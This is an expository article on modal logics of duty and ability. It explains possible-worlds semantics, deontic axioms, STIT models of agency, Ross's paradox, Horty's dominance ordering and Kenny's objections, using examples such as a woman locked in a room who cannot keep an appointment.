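# Modal logics of duty and ability: how MUST-DO and ABLE-TO-DO are modelled, and why they are not duals

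## The two operators and the models that interpret them

Modal logic deals with words such as "must", "may", "can" and "necessarily". Two of its branches are deontic logic, which formalises reasoning about obligation and permission, and the logic of agency, which does the same for what people do and could do. A logic that combines them has one operator for duty and one for ability. MUST φ means "the agent has a duty that φ", and ABLE φ means "the agent is able to bring about φ", where φ stands for any statement.

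An everyday case shows what such a logic has to get right. Nora has promised to meet Tom at the station at noon. At half past eleven a caretaker, who thinks the building is empty, locks the door of the upstairs room she is working in. She must go, because she promised, but she cannot. Being locked in does not give her a duty to stay away from the station. If g stands for "Nora is at the station at noon" and ¬ for "not", these three judgements are MUST g, ¬ABLE g and ¬MUST ¬g. Some philosophers would dispute the first, on the ground that a duty lapses once the agent cannot meet it, but the third is uncontroversial.

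In standard modal logic, "not possible that φ" is equivalent to "necessary that not φ". If ability replaces possibility and duty replaces necessity, this equivalence wrongly implies that Nora, who cannot leave because the door is locked, has a duty to stay in. The following sections explain how a logic can avoid this result and how to test whether it does.

English makes it easy to confuse prohibition with inability, because "can't" expresses both. "You can't have another beer" forbids something, while "I can't hear you from the kitchen" reports an inability. The online textbook *Logic 2* sorts such uses into flavours of modality. "John must leave" is deontic, since it concerns norms. The statement that nobody can travel from Auckland to Sydney by train is circumstantial, since the obstacle is an ocean rather than a rule.

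### Possible worlds and duality

The truth of "A and B" depends only on whether A and B are each true, but the truth of "Necessarily A" depends on more than whether A is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* gives the examples "Dogs are dogs" and "Dogs are pets", which are both true, although only the first is necessary. Logicians therefore evaluate modal statements across many possible worlds, each of which is a complete way things could go.

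A model has three ingredients: a set of worlds, a record of which basic statements are true in which worlds, and an accessibility relation, which fixes for each world the other worlds that count as possible from there. The box □ and the diamond ◇ then work as "all" and "some":

- □φ is true at a world w if φ is true at every world accessible from w.
- ◇φ is true at w if φ is true at at least one world accessible from w.

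Which worlds count as accessible depends on what is being modelled. For duty, they are the ideal worlds, in which the agent meets their duties. For what people can still affect, they are the worlds that somebody's action might yet bring about.

An example model has three worlds. In w1 Nora's library book is overdue, in w2 she has returned it on time by post, and in w3 she has returned it on time in person. The letter p stands for "the book came back on time", which is true at w2 and w3, and q stands for "the book came back by post", which is true only at w2. Both w2 and w3 are accessible from w1, only w2 is accessible from w2, and no world is accessible from w3. At w1, □p is true because p is true at both accessible worlds, ◇q is true because q is true at w2, and □q is false because q is false at w3.

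Now ask whether ◇¬p is true at w1. That would take an accessible world in which the book is late, and there is none, so ¬◇¬p is true. But this is just what □p amounts to: p holds everywhere if there is nowhere that it fails. The reasoning is general and gives the equivalence

□φ ↔ ¬◇¬φ

together with its mirror image, ◇φ ↔ ¬□¬φ. The dual of an operator X is "not X not", so □ and ◇ are duals of each other. "Always" and "at some time" are duals too, and so, on the usual view, are "the law requires" and "the law allows". A system with duals needs only one of the pair as a basic symbol, because the other is an abbreviation.

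*Logic 2* stipulates that □ and ◇ are duals, whether or not the corresponding equivalences hold in English, and follows the convention of reserving the two symbols for pairs of duals. MUST and ABLE already have meanings of their own, so nobody can make them duals by stipulation without changing what one of them means.

Saying that something is possible seems to convey that it is not necessary, which can raise a doubt about duality, but ◇φ does not entail ¬□φ. If it did, then since ◇φ is ¬□¬φ by duality, ¬□¬φ would entail ¬□φ, and by contraposition □φ would entail □¬φ. Whatever is necessary would then be necessarily false, which is absurd. The inference is better explained as conversational. A speaker who knew that φ was necessary would have been more helpful to say so, so the listener infers from the weaker statement that the speaker could not make the stronger one. The same issue arises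 with "may" and "able". For example, "you may go" does not entail that you need not.

### Three axioms

Different flavours of modality obey different laws. Three matter for duty and ability, and each goes with a condition on accessibility.

| Axiom | Formula | Condition on accessibility | An instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ) | none | If it is settled that Nora is late if the door stays shut, and settled that the door stays shut, then it is settled that she is late. |
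| D | □φ → ◇φ | every world has access to at least one world | If the library requires Nora to return the book, it permits her to return it. |
| T | □φ → φ | every world has access to itself | If it is settled that the door is locked, the door is locked. |

K holds in every model of this kind, because if all accessible worlds satisfy both φ and "if φ then ψ", they also satisfy ψ. The weakest system, also called K, consists of this axiom, propositional logic and a rule that turns any theorem φ into the theorem □φ. Logicians call this system and its extensions normal modal logics.

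T (some texts call it M) fails in the library model. At w1, □p is true and p is false, which is possible only because w1 has no access to itself. T should fail for duty, since people break rules and return library books late. It is correct when □ is read as "nobody can change the fact that".

D fails at w3. No world is accessible from w3, so every □ statement is vacuously true there, including both □q and □¬q, and every ◇ statement is false. If □ is read as obligation and ◇ as permission, everything is obligatory at w3 and nothing is permitted. Most deontic logicians adopt D to rule out such worlds, but those who think a person can face a real conflict of duties have a reason not to. D is weaker than T, because a world with access to itself has access to at least one world.

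### Moments and choices

Duty and ability both need an agent, but neither □ nor ◇ mentions one. In *The existential theory and Kenny's challenges*, a set of seminar notes on ability, Mandelkern (2024) distinguishes the claim that John can stand while Ernie balances on his shoulders from the claim that Ernie can balance there while John stands. Both claims involve the same state of affairs but different abilities. Duties also depend on the agent. In an example from *Logic 2*, Amy has promised to play with Betty, and Betty may have promised not to play with Amy. "It ought to be that Amy plays with Betty" doesn't specify whose duty it is.

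One prominent remedy is a family of logics called STIT, for "seeing to it that". Herzig, Lorini and Troquard (2018), in *Action theories*, trace it to Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff's thesis that any sentence about what an agent does can take the form "i sees to it that φ". For example, "Nora rings Tom" becomes "Nora sees to it that Tom's phone rings". The analysis keeps the result of the action but omits the means.

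The models divide worlds into moments, and divide each moment into choices for each agent. A moment is the set of worlds that can still become actual now. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, put worlds in the same moment when they have the same past. An agent's choices correspond to the actions available to them, so two worlds in a moment belong to the same choice if the agent does the same thing now in both. By acting, the agent narrows the possible worlds to one choice, and other people and chance determine which of those worlds becomes actual.

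In the formulation of van Berkel and Lyon (2026), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, there are two accessibility relations, "in the same moment" and "in the same choice of agent i", the second lying inside the first. Each is an equivalence relation, the kind that sorts things into separate groups as "has the same birthday as" sorts people. The older models are trees of moments in which a world is a complete path from past to future. The flat version looks at one moment at a time, which is enough for most of the questions here. It has two clauses:

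- □φ, "φ is settled", is true at w if φ is true in every world of the moment.
- [i]φ, "agent i sees to it that φ", is true at w if φ is true in every world of the choice that i makes at w.

From here on, □φ means that φ is true in every world of the moment, unless the text gives □ another meaning, and ◇φ means that φ is true in at least one of those worlds. The dual of [i]φ is ⟨i⟩φ, which means that i's choice does not rule out φ.

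Nora, in her locked room, has a phone. Her moment contains four worlds and offers her two choices. If she dials Tom's number, the result is one of these:

- w1: Tom's phone rings, he answers, and he learns that she is held up.
- w2: Tom's phone rings, he does not answer, and he learns nothing.

If she leaves the phone alone, it is one of these:

- w3: a colleague who has heard about the door rings Tom and tells him.
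- w4: nobody rings, and Tom learns nothing.

Suppose w1 is what happens. The door is locked, Nora dials, and Tom learns of the delay. It is settled that the door is locked, because it is locked in all four worlds. It is not settled that Nora dials, because she could have left the phone alone. But she sees to it that she dials, since she does so in both worlds that her choice allows. Tom's learning of the delay is neither settled nor something she sees to. He learns through her call, but the same act would have led to w2 if he had ignored the call.

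The three notions stand in a fixed order:

□φ → [i]φ → φ

Whatever is true throughout the moment is true throughout every choice within it, and whatever is true throughout the agent's choice is true in the actual world, because that world belongs to the choice. Neither implication holds in reverse. It is true throughout the agent's choice that Nora dials, but not throughout the moment. It is true in the actual world that Tom learns of the delay, but not throughout the agent's choice.

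The first arrow has a consequence that sounds wrong. Since it is settled that the door is locked, Nora sees to it that the door is locked, and likewise that two and two make four. Herzig and colleagues describe a stricter, deliberative operator, which also requires that φ could have been false: [i]φ ∧ ◇¬φ. Under this operator, Nora sees to it that she dials but not that the door is locked. The simpler operator has the advantage of being normal, obeying K and T with "in the same choice" as its accessibility relation, and the stricter one can be defined from it.

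### Two places for "not"

A person can be unable to do something, and a person can be able not to do it. The first is ¬ABLE φ, with the "not" outside, and the second is ABLE ¬φ, with the "not" inside. To see how far they come apart, let ABLE φ mean for now that some choice in the moment guarantees φ, or ◇[i]φ in symbols. The four worlds then supply every combination:

| φ | ABLE φ | ABLE ¬φ |
|---|---|---|
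| Nora dials Tom's number | yes | yes |
| Tom's phone rings | yes | no |
| Nora is at the station at noon | no | yes |
| Tom learns of the delay | no | no |

In the last row, neither choice guarantees that Tom learns and neither guarantees that he does not, so Nora lacks both abilities. She is unable to ensure that he learns even though it is possible, since he does learn in w1 and w3. In the third row, being at the station is both impossible and beyond her ability. The "yes" there is trivial, because she is not at the station whichever choice she makes.

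The first row is the ordinary case. Mandelkern discusses Anthony Kenny's example of John, who can be a smoker and can be a non-smoker. John cannot exercise both abilities in the same world, since he would have to smoke and not smoke in it. Duties are different because axiom D excludes the pair MUST φ and MUST ¬φ.

Inability is also distinct from the weaker conditions of being unwilling to act and leaving an ability unused. Wang (2026) observes in *A Logic of Inability* that a locked door makes a person unable to enter, not just unwilling. An agent may also be unable to ensure φ even when φ is true, as with Tom and the news in w1.

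Even "able not to do" has two readings once the formula contains an action. van Berkel and Lyon find both in Michael Stocker's remark that people act freely only if they can do an act and "are able not to do it". On one reading, the agent has a choice that guarantees that φ is false. On the other, she has a choice by which she merely refrains from seeing to it that φ. Nora refrains from making Tom's phone ring if she leaves her own phone alone, but she cannot guarantee that his stays silent, because the colleague may ring.

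With duty there are three places. In the example of Amy and Betty, let p be "Amy plays with Betty" and let a be Amy:

- MUST [a]¬p: Amy has a duty to see to it that she does not play with Betty.
- MUST ¬[a]p: Amy has a duty not to see to it that she plays with Betty.
- ¬MUST [a]p: Amy has no duty to see to it that she plays with Betty.

Only the third leaves Amy free to do as she likes. Rong and Ding find the same ambiguity in legal permission. An author's freedom to publish a paper might mean that the author has no duty to prevent its publication, ¬MUST [a]¬p, or no duty to refrain from publishing it, ¬MUST ¬[a]p. The two formulas are equivalent when p already describes something the author sees to.

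The faulty inference about Nora goes from ¬ABLE g, with "not" outside the ability operator, to MUST ¬g, with "not" inside the duty operator. The corresponding inference from ¬◇φ to □¬φ is valid because □ and ◇ are duals.

### The decisions a designer faces

Building a logic of duty and ability requires deciding how to model each and how to connect them.

Duty is usually modelled as truth in every ideal world, but logics differ on whether those worlds must lie inside the present moment. In van Berkel and Lyon's minimal logic they need not, so Nora can have a duty to be at the station even though she isn't there in any of her four worlds. Earlier deontic versions of STIT place the ideal worlds inside the moment, so she cannot have this duty.

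Ability has a weak reading, on which one suitable world is enough, and a strong one, on which the agent needs a choice that guarantees the result. Tom's learning of the delay counts as an ability only on the weak reading. Logics also differ on whether the operator captures general ability or ability at a particular moment. Nora has the general ability to walk to the station because she has not forgotten how. Similarly, Herzig and colleagues mention a logic, due to Dag Elgesem, in which a lion in a zoo can catch a zebra. In STIT, ability is relative to the moment, so a lion with no zebra in reach lacks that ability.

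The two operators may be unconnected, or they may be linked by a version of "ought implies can", the principle that agents have duties to do only what they can do. van Berkel and Lyon formalise ten versions. One of the weakest requires only that an agent's duties be consistent with one another. A stronger one requires that what the agent ought to do can become actual now, which excludes a duty to open a window when one is tied to a chair. The version they name "control" requires that the agent be able to see to φ and also able to see to ¬φ. Nora's duty to be at the station survives the locked door under the first of these versions but not under the other two. All ten start from a duty, whereas the inference that Nora must stay in the room goes from an inability to a duty, so a designer who adopts one of the ten still has to check whether the finished logic allows that inference.

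## Modelling duty as truth in every ideal world

In the most common model of duty, the two deontic operators work as "all" and "some" over the agent's ideal worlds:

- MUST φ is true at a world w if φ is true in every world that is ideal for the agent from the standpoint of w.
- MAY φ is true at w if φ is true in at least one such world.

These are the clauses for □ and ◇ with "ideal for the agent" as the accessibility relation. Suppose exactly one world, w5, is ideal for Nora. In w5 the caretaker leaves the door unlocked, and Nora is at the station at noon. Because g is true in w5, MUST g is true at each of the four worlds still open to her, although g is false in all four.

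The clause would be circular as a definition of duty, since the ideal worlds are the ones in which the agent does their duty. Ethics, the law or the library's rules determine what duties someone has, and the clause determines only which duties follow from others.

*Deontic Logic*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic 2*, explains why MAY is modelled as truth in some ideal world. Whatever happens in an ideal world conforms to the norms, so the norms permit it. If something happens in no ideal world, it cannot happen without breaking some norm, so it is not permitted. MAY φ is therefore equivalent to ¬MUST ¬φ.

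An exercise in the same chapter casts doubt on this duality. In a world without sentient beings or anything else that could introduce norms, nothing is obligatory. By duality, everything is then permitted, but one might prefer to say that nothing is, since nobody has permitted anything. MAY expresses only the absence of a duty to the contrary, so a logic that also covers granted permissions needs another operator for them.

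Axiom T, MUST φ → φ, fails for duty, as the overdue library book shows. Its dual, φ → MAY φ, also fails, because forbidden things happen. So we can't infer whether an act is required, permitted or forbidden from the fact that somebody does it.

Axiom D, MUST φ → MAY φ, holds if there is always at least one ideal world. It rules out having both a duty that φ and a duty that ¬φ, which looks too strict, because people do face conflicting demands. *Logic 2* gives the example of someone who has promised to cook dinner and whose child then needs urgent medical care. The usual answer is that the promise creates a prima facie duty, which other considerations can override. MUST stands for the duty that remains when everything has been weighed, here the duty to look after the child.

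Anyone who thinks that some conflicts of duty remain after the duties are weighed cannot allow for them just by dropping D. Suppose Nora has promised one person to be at the station at noon and another person to be elsewhere then, and that both duties stand. An ideal world would have to make both g and ¬g true, so there are no ideal worlds. Everything is then a duty, as at w3 in the library model, so Nora would also have a duty to set the station on fire. Logicians who want to allow conflicts have to weaken more than D. McNamara (2004) does this in several systems in *Agential obligation as non-agential personal obligation plus agency*.

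### From von Wright to the standard system

The analogy between duty and necessity is much older than possible-worlds semantics. Leibniz wrote in 1671 that the relations of Aristotle's modal logic carry over to the obligatory, the permitted and the prohibited. Ernst Mally built a formal system of duty in 1926, but it implies that whatever ought to be the case is the case, so it cannot represent an unfulfilled duty.

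Modern deontic logic begins with Georg Henrik von Wright's *Deontic Logic* (1951). Von Wright took permission as basic. An act is forbidden if it is not permitted, and obligatory if its negation is forbidden. He applied his operators to kinds of acts, such as theft or smoking, instead of sentences, and used truth tables to decide which formulas were laws. The tables rested on two principles. The first is that a disjunction of acts, such as talking loudly or smoking, is permitted if and only if at least one of the acts is. The second, the Principle of Permission, is that at least one of any act and its negation is permitted, which amounts to axiom D. He argued for it on linguistic grounds, saying that we are not prepared to call the same act both obligatory and forbidden.

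What logicians now call standard deontic logic emerged in the 1960s, as did its formal semantics, according to the historical survey by Hilpinen and McNamara, *Deontic Logic*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* sets it out as propositional logic with two axioms and a rule:

- MUST(φ → ψ) → (MUST φ → MUST ψ)
- MUST φ → ¬MUST ¬φ
- If φ is a theorem, so is MUST φ.

This is the normal modal logic K plus axiom D. Its theorems are exactly the formulas that are true at every world of every model in which each world has at least one ideal world.

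The system leaves open whether all worlds share the same ideal worlds. In the textbook's example, Norman cycles without a top hat in a world whose traffic laws require one. On a relativist conception, the laws of his own world apply, so he breaks the law. On an absolutist conception, our laws always apply, so he does not break the law. The two conceptions validate the same formulas except where one deontic operator is nested inside another, as in "it ought to be that people do what they ought to do".

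### Duties that nobody could break

The rule that turns theorems into duties has an odd result. "Nora is at the station at noon or she is not" is true in every world, including every ideal one, so the rule gives Nora a duty that it be true.

Von Wright anticipated this result but did not accept it. By his Principle of Deontic Contingency, an act that people perform whatever they do, such as smoking or not smoking, need not be a duty, and a contradictory act, such as smoking and not smoking, need not be forbidden. He thought neither ordinary language nor logic settled the matter, so it was most plausible to leave such duties neither provable nor refutable. The standard system nevertheless includes the rule that whatever is provable is obligatory, mainly for convenience, because the rule places deontic logic in the well-studied family of normal modal logics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy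 notes that few people have defended the rule on its merits.

Van Berkel and Lyon leave MUST as it is and use it to define a "deliberative" duty, MUST φ ∧ ◇¬φ, which adds the condition that φ could turn out false. This excludes tautologies and duties that hold only because nothing else is possible. They also define a stronger version, MUST φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ, which requires the agent to have a choice that guarantees φ is false. However, deliberative duties do not always extend to their consequences. If Nora has a deliberative duty that φ and ψ both be true, and φ is already settled, she has no deliberative duty that φ.

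### Ross's letter

Duties also spread to weaker claims. Since φ → (φ ∨ ψ) is a theorem, the rule gives MUST(φ → (φ ∨ ψ)), and the first axiom turns this into

MUST φ → MUST(φ ∨ ψ).

If Nora has a duty to post a letter, then on this model she posts it in every ideal world. She therefore posts it or burns it in every ideal world, so she also has a duty to post it or burn it.

Alf Ross introduced the example in 1941 to attack the idea that one command can follow from another. Hansen recounts in *The Paradoxes of Deontic Logic* that Walter Dubislav and Jørgen Jørgensen had proposed deriving commands by describing the state in which someone has obeyed the original command, drawing a consequence from that description, and turning the consequence back into a command. This method derives "Post the letter or burn it!" from "Post the letter!", and one can obey the derived command by burning the letter.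 Any conduct, however bad, obeys infinitely many commands derived in this way, so they are useless as guides to action.

The inference is less troubling for duties, because the duty to post the letter remains in force and burning it breaks that duty. Many logicians conclude that there is no problem to solve. Dagfinn Føllesdal and Risto Hilpinen find the inference no stranger than the step from p to "p or q". Von Wright first called it odd and later "not in the least paradoxical". The oddity may also come from what the sentence suggests in conversation. Telling Nora that she ought to post the letter or burn it seems to offer her a choice, so a speaker who knew that she ought to post it would mislead her, even though the sentence is true.

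Others think the standard clause gets the meaning of "ought" wrong. *Deontic Modality and the Semantics of Choice* connects Ross's puzzle with a puzzle about permission. "You may have tea or coffee" seems to allow either drink, whereas MAY(φ ∨ ψ) is true even if only one of them is allowed. The paper offers a single new account of "may", "ought" and "or" to cover both puzzles.

A third approach is to restrict the inference. Sven Danielsson proposed that a duty to do A and B should yield a duty to do A only if A and B are suitably independent. This blocks the direct route to Ross's conclusion, but Hansen reopens it with one extra duty. Let A be posting the letter, B burning it and C writing it, and suppose that the agent ought to write it and post it. "A and C" is logically equivalent to

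(A ∨ B) ∧ ((A ∨ ¬B) ∧ C).

Someone who neither posts nor burns a letter may or may not have written one, so the right-hand part can be true or false while the left-hand part is false. This meets Danielsson's test for independence, so the agent again has a duty to post the letter or burn it.

Hansen suggests clarifying that MUST φ means φ is necessary for satisfying all the demands on the agent. If posting the letter is necessary, so is posting it or burning it, but it doesn't follow that burning it would be enough. The same reading handles a case that Danielsson's restriction doesn't cover. If someone ought to keep the window closed and play the piano, the standard system implies that they ought to play the piano, although playing it with the window open may be forbidden. On Hansen's reading, playing is necessary for meeting the demand but not sufficient.

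This seems the right way to read the operator, because being true in every ideal world is the same as being necessary for meeting all the demands. But on this reading, MUST is a poor translation of the English "ought" whenever the sentence contains "or". Linguists and philosophers of language still argue about that mismatch, and the handbook chapter *Deontic Modal Expressions* (2025) includes Ross's paradox among its key topics.

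### Circumstances and the best available worlds

So far the ideal worlds need not share the agent's situation, which causes problems for duties that arise from that situation. The textbook's example is a passer-by who sees a baby drowning in a pond. In many worlds, everyone respects every norm and the passer-by rescues nobody, because the baby never fell in. The clause for MUST therefore implies that the passer-by has no duty to rescue the baby.

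*Logic 2* holds the circumstances fixed, such as the baby being in the water, and counts MUST φ as true if φ is true in the best of the worlds that those circumstances allow. It uses the best worlds instead of ideal ones because the circumstances may already include a wrong. In a puzzle due to Arthur Prior, Smith has been injured in a robbery and Jones can help. Every world that matches the circumstances contains the robbery, so none of them is ideal, and if only ideal worlds counted, everything would again be a duty. Jones helps Smith in the best of these worlds, so he has a duty to help.

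Calling some worlds "best" requires a ranking, and one simple way to rank worlds is to give each a number. *Session 10*, a set of course notes from the Ruhr University Bochum, describes a proposal of this kind by the philosopher John Horty. In his proposal, the number might reflect the amount of happiness or suffering in a world, and the ideal worlds are those with the highest number.

### Keep five dollars or stake them

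Horty also showed what goes wrong if such a ranking decides what an agent ought to do. The review of his 2001 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Agency and Deontic Logic*, gives the numbers. Someone has $5 and can either keep it or stake it, double or nothing, on the toss of a coin. Let the value of a world be the money she ends up with:

| Choice | The coin lands her way | The coin lands against her |
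|---|---|---|
| Stake the $5 | 10 | 0 |
| Keep the $5 | 5 | 5 |

The best world is the one in which she ends up with $10. She gambles in that world, so by the best-world rule it ought to be that she gambles. Most people would say she has no duty to gamble. The probabilities make no difference to the rule, because even if she had one chance in a million of winning, the best world would still be the one in which she gambles and wins.

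The trouble comes from moving between judgements about outcomes and judgements about choices. "It ought to be that she gambles and wins" is a reasonable judgement, from her point of view, about how things might go. "She ought to gamble" is a judgement about a choice, and the coin determines which of two worlds that choice leads to, so gambling does not guarantee her the best one.

Horty (1996), in *Agency and obligation*, therefore ranks choices instead of single worlds, using a dominance ordering adapted from decision theory. One choice dominates another if it is never worse, whatever happens outside the agent's control, and is sometimes better. If the agent has finitely many choices, she has a duty that φ just when every undominated choice guarantees φ. Staking the money is better than keeping it if the coin lands her way (10 against 5) and worse otherwise (0 against 5). Neither choice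 dominates the other, so she has no duty to gamble and no duty to refrain.

With other payoffs, the rule can produce a duty. If she got her stake back whenever she lost, gambling would yield 10 or 5, while keeping the money would always yield 5. Gambling would then dominate keeping the money, so she would have a duty to gamble.

Dominance avoids the unwanted duty but is undemanding. Because it ignores probabilities, it does not require the gambler to keep her money even when she has one chance in a million of winning. Horty's operator is also a normal modal operator, so both earlier problems remain. Tautologies are still duties, and a duty to post a letter still implies a duty to post it or burn it.

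McNamara doubts that every duty is a duty to do something. In one of his examples, borrowed from Christen Krogh and Henning Herrestad, a manager has an obligation that the board receive the firm's financial statement every month. An assistant sends it without the manager's consent, and the obligation is fulfilled although the manager has done nothing. Nobody else could have fulfilled a duty that the manager send the statement personally. McNamara's basic notion is therefore an obligation that belongs to a particular person but need not concern an action, "Doe is obligated to be such that φ". He expresses duties to act by putting an agency operator in the scope of this obligation, as in MUST [i]φ.

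He remarks that Horty's objections do not readily apply to this approach, because they target the impersonal "it ought to be that". The gambling case suggests why. McNamara's ideal worlds are those in which all the demands on the agent are met, and nobody demands that she win a bet. A world in which she keeps her $5 is as ideal as one in which she wins, so no duty to gamble follows. The best-world rule goes wrong because it picks out the ideal worlds by an outcome that she cannot secure.

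### Five conditions on the ideal worlds

In *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic*, van Berkel and Lyon (2019) use models that have the moments and choices of STIT and, for each agent, a relation that picks out the ideal worlds. Conditions on this relation replace Horty's numerical utilities. In their later paper on "ought implies can", they number the conditions D1 to D5. D1 always holds, and a designer can adopt any combination of the other four, depending on which of the ten links between duty and ability the logic should contain.

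| Condition | In words | What it makes valid |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | All worlds in a moment have the same ideal worlds. | ◇MUST φ → □MUST φ |
| D2 | There is at least one ideal world. | MUST φ → MAY φ |
| D3 | Every ideal world lies inside the moment. | □φ → MUST φ |
| D4 | If a world is ideal, so is every other world in the same choice. | MUST φ → MUST [i]φ |
| D5 | Some choice consists entirely of ideal worlds. | with D3: MUST φ → ◇[i]φ |

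D1 is a compromise between the absolutist and relativist views. Duties can change from one moment to the next, but within a moment they do not depend on what the agent goes on to do, so Nora cannot shed a duty by deciding to leave her phone alone. D2 restates axiom D.

#### D3: ideal worlds inside the moment

Whether Nora has a duty to be at the station depends on D3. She has the duty if w5 can be her only ideal world, but not if her ideal worlds must come from w1 to w4.

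The older deontic STIT logics had D3 built in, because they compared the utilities only of worlds in the same moment. Van Berkel and Lyon point out that if ideal worlds always lie inside the moment, "her duties are consistent" and "what she ought to do can still happen" become equivalent, so nobody can accept the first while rejecting the second. D3 also turns whatever is settled into a duty, which matters later for acts the agent cannot do.

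Giving up D3 also has a drawback. Suppose w5 is Nora's only ideal world. At half past eleven, behind a locked door, she presumably ought to ring Tom. But in w5 she is on her way to meet him and has no reason to ring. If she does not ring him in w5, the clause gives her a duty not to ring. The drowning baby example raises the same problem. Ideal worlds outside the moment preserve the duty she is about to break, and the best worlds inside it give her the duty to make up for breaking it, but one set of ideal worlds cannot do both. The textbook chapter suggests that the circumstances we hold fixed may vary with the conversation. It notes that "Jones ought to be here" can be true even if it is settled that Jones is somewhere else. A designer who wants both of Nora's duties at once could use two duty operators, one with D3 and one without.

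#### D4: ideal worlds in whole choices

Now suppose that D3 holds and that what matters is that Tom learns of the delay. He learns of it in w1, where Nora dials and he answers, and in w3, where a colleague tells him. If w1 is the only ideal world, Nora has a duty that Tom learn of the delay, but no duty to see to it that he learns, because her choice in w1 is also compatible with w2, in which he ignores the call. The logic distinguishes what ought to be the case for her from what she ought to see to. *Refining Labelled Systems for Modal and Constructive Logics with Applications* (2021) gives an example of the same form, in which it ought to be the case for an agent that the apartment door is open, whoever opens it.

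D4 removes the distinction. Nora's dialling leads to either w1 or w2, so if w1 is ideal, w2 must be too. Her ideal worlds are then w1 and w2, and she has a duty to dial but no duty that Tom learn anything. If w1 and w3, the two worlds in which he learns, were both ideal, all four worlds would have to be, and her only duties would be to bring about what is already settled.

D4 also blocks the step that made gambling a duty. The world in which the gambler wins $10 can be ideal only if the world in which she loses everything is ideal too, because both belong to the same choice.

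D5 is weaker than D2 and D4 together. It requires at least one choice whose worlds are all ideal, but allows other choices to contain both ideal and non-ideal worlds. Let w1, w2 and w3 be ideal and w4 not. Every world in Nora's choice to dial is ideal, so D5 holds, even though w3 belongs to the same choice as w4. It is her duty that she dial or Tom learn of the delay, since at least one of these is true in each ideal world. She can guarantee this by dialling, but it is not her duty to see to it, because in w3 it is true only thanks to the colleague.

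Van Berkel and Lyon proved that D1, D2, D3 and D4 together yield exactly the logic of Horty's dominance rule. The same formulas are valid in these models as when dominance over utilities fixes the duties, so the utilities add no theorems. They do matter in particular cases. The conditions guarantee that the gambler's ideal worlds make up one or both of her choices, but they allow staking the money to be her only ideal choice. Making both choices ideal requires the dominance rule or some other view about what she ought to do.

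## Modelling ability as possibility

If MUST φ means that φ is true in every ideal world, the simplest counterpart for ability is truth in some world that the facts leave open:

- ABLE φ is true at a world w if φ is true in at least one world compatible with the relevant facts about w.

This is the clause for ◇ with "compatible with the relevant facts" as the accessibility relation. *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan 2016) calls it the orthodox account and traces it to Risto Hilpinen (1969), David Lewis (1976) and Angelika Kratzer (1977, 1981).

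Which facts are relevant depends on the conversation. In a passage that Mandelkern quotes, Lewis says that an ape can't speak Finnish but he can, because his larynx and nervous system, unlike the ape's, don't rule it out. But he warns against taking him to Helsinki as an interpreter. He has never learned Finnish, and that fact is incompatible with his speaking it. So "Lewis can speak Finnish" is true relative to the smaller set of facts and false relative to the larger one. Adding facts can only rule out worlds, so it can remove abilities but never create them.

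The same goes for Nora. Her legs and her knowledge of the route are compatible with her being at the station at noon, but the locked door is not. If the relevant facts include everything that nobody can now affect, the accessible worlds are exactly the worlds of the moment, and ABLE φ amounts to ◇φ, so inability is the same as impossibility.

Some uses of "can" depend on more than facts. A parent who says "I can't come to the party, I have to look after my children" knows that nothing physically prevents them from coming. Kratzer therefore adds a ranking of worlds by norms or goals, so that "can" concerns only the highest-ranked worlds among those compatible with the facts. Schwarz (2020) points out in *Ability and possibility* that one meaning then serves for ability, permission and sentences like "hydrangeas can grow here". The account also explains why "ought" implies "can": whatever someone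 does in all the best accessible worlds, they do in some accessible world. This works only if duty and ability draw on the same worlds, which they don't if Nora's only ideal world lies outside her moment.

### Kenny's four objections

In 1976 Anthony Kenny argued that no semantics of this kind can capture ability. He distinguished abilities from dispositions, such as the power of water to dissolve salt. Salt dissolves once it is in water, but someone who can speak German may choose to say nothing, even in Germany. Kenny read "I can" as "I can bring it about that", so that the operator applies to a statement. He then tested this operator against the laws that ◇ obeys in S4, where accessibility is reflexive and transitive.

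One of these laws, which philosophers call Success, is that doing something implies being able to do it:

φ → ABLE φ

In Kenny's counterexamples, people succeed by luck. A hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in a lifetime without having the ability to hit it. Kenny could never remember whether "seize" is an exception to the rule about "i" before "e", so he guessed, and half the time he spelled the word correctly although he could not spell it. He allowed that one performance can prove an ability if the feat is too hard to do by luck, such as pushing one's wife in a wheelbarrow along a tightrope across Niagara Falls.

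Success is hard to reject on the possibility analysis. The actual world is compatible with all the facts about itself, so it is accessible, and whatever happens in it is possible. Success can fail only if, as Mandelkern puts it, the context can hold fixed things that are not facts. Kratzer's ranking of worlds allows this. If the parent neglects the children and goes to the party, the actual world is not among the highest-ranked, and "I can't come" may still have been true.

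Another law of S4 is that being able to become able implies being able:

ABLE ABLE φ → ABLE φ

Kenny imagines applying for a post in a German department. He could learn German by taking courses for three years, but he would be wrong to tell the interviewers that he can speak it. This objection does little damage to modelling ability as possibility, because the law it targets, that whatever is possibly possible is possible, holds only if accessibility is transitive (whatever is accessible from an accessible world is itself accessible), and many normal modal logics drop that condition. Lewis's point about context also explains why the inference is tempting. When we say that someone can acquire German, we let their training vary, but when we say that they can speak it, we usually hold their training fixed.

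Kenny's other two objections go deeper, because they concern a law that follows from axiom K and so holds for every accessibility relation:

ABLE(φ ∨ ψ) ↔ (ABLE φ ∨ ABLE ψ)

If ability is modelled as possibility, anyone able to bring about "φ or ψ" must be able to bring about φ or able to bring about ψ, because φ or ψ is true in any accessible world where "φ or ψ" is true. Kenny objects with the example of drawing from a pack of cards. He can pick a card that is red or black on request, but he can't pick a red one on request, nor can he pick a black one. Similarly, a darts player may be sure of hitting the board without being sure of hitting the top half when told to, or the bottom half when told to.

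The law's right-to-left direction implies that anyone able to do something is also able to bring about a tautology. Kenny objects that the President of the United States has the power to bring it about that Moscow is destroyed, but it doesn't follow that he has the power to bring it about that Moscow is either destroyed or not destroyed, a power that nearly all philosophers have denied even to God. Mandelkern finds this convincing for "can bring it about that" but doubts that it extends to plain "can". The objection resembles the earlier problem of Nora seeing to it that two and two make four, which the deliberative operator avoids by requiring that φ could have been false. Adding the same condition to ABLE would answer Kenny's objection without abandoning possible worlds.

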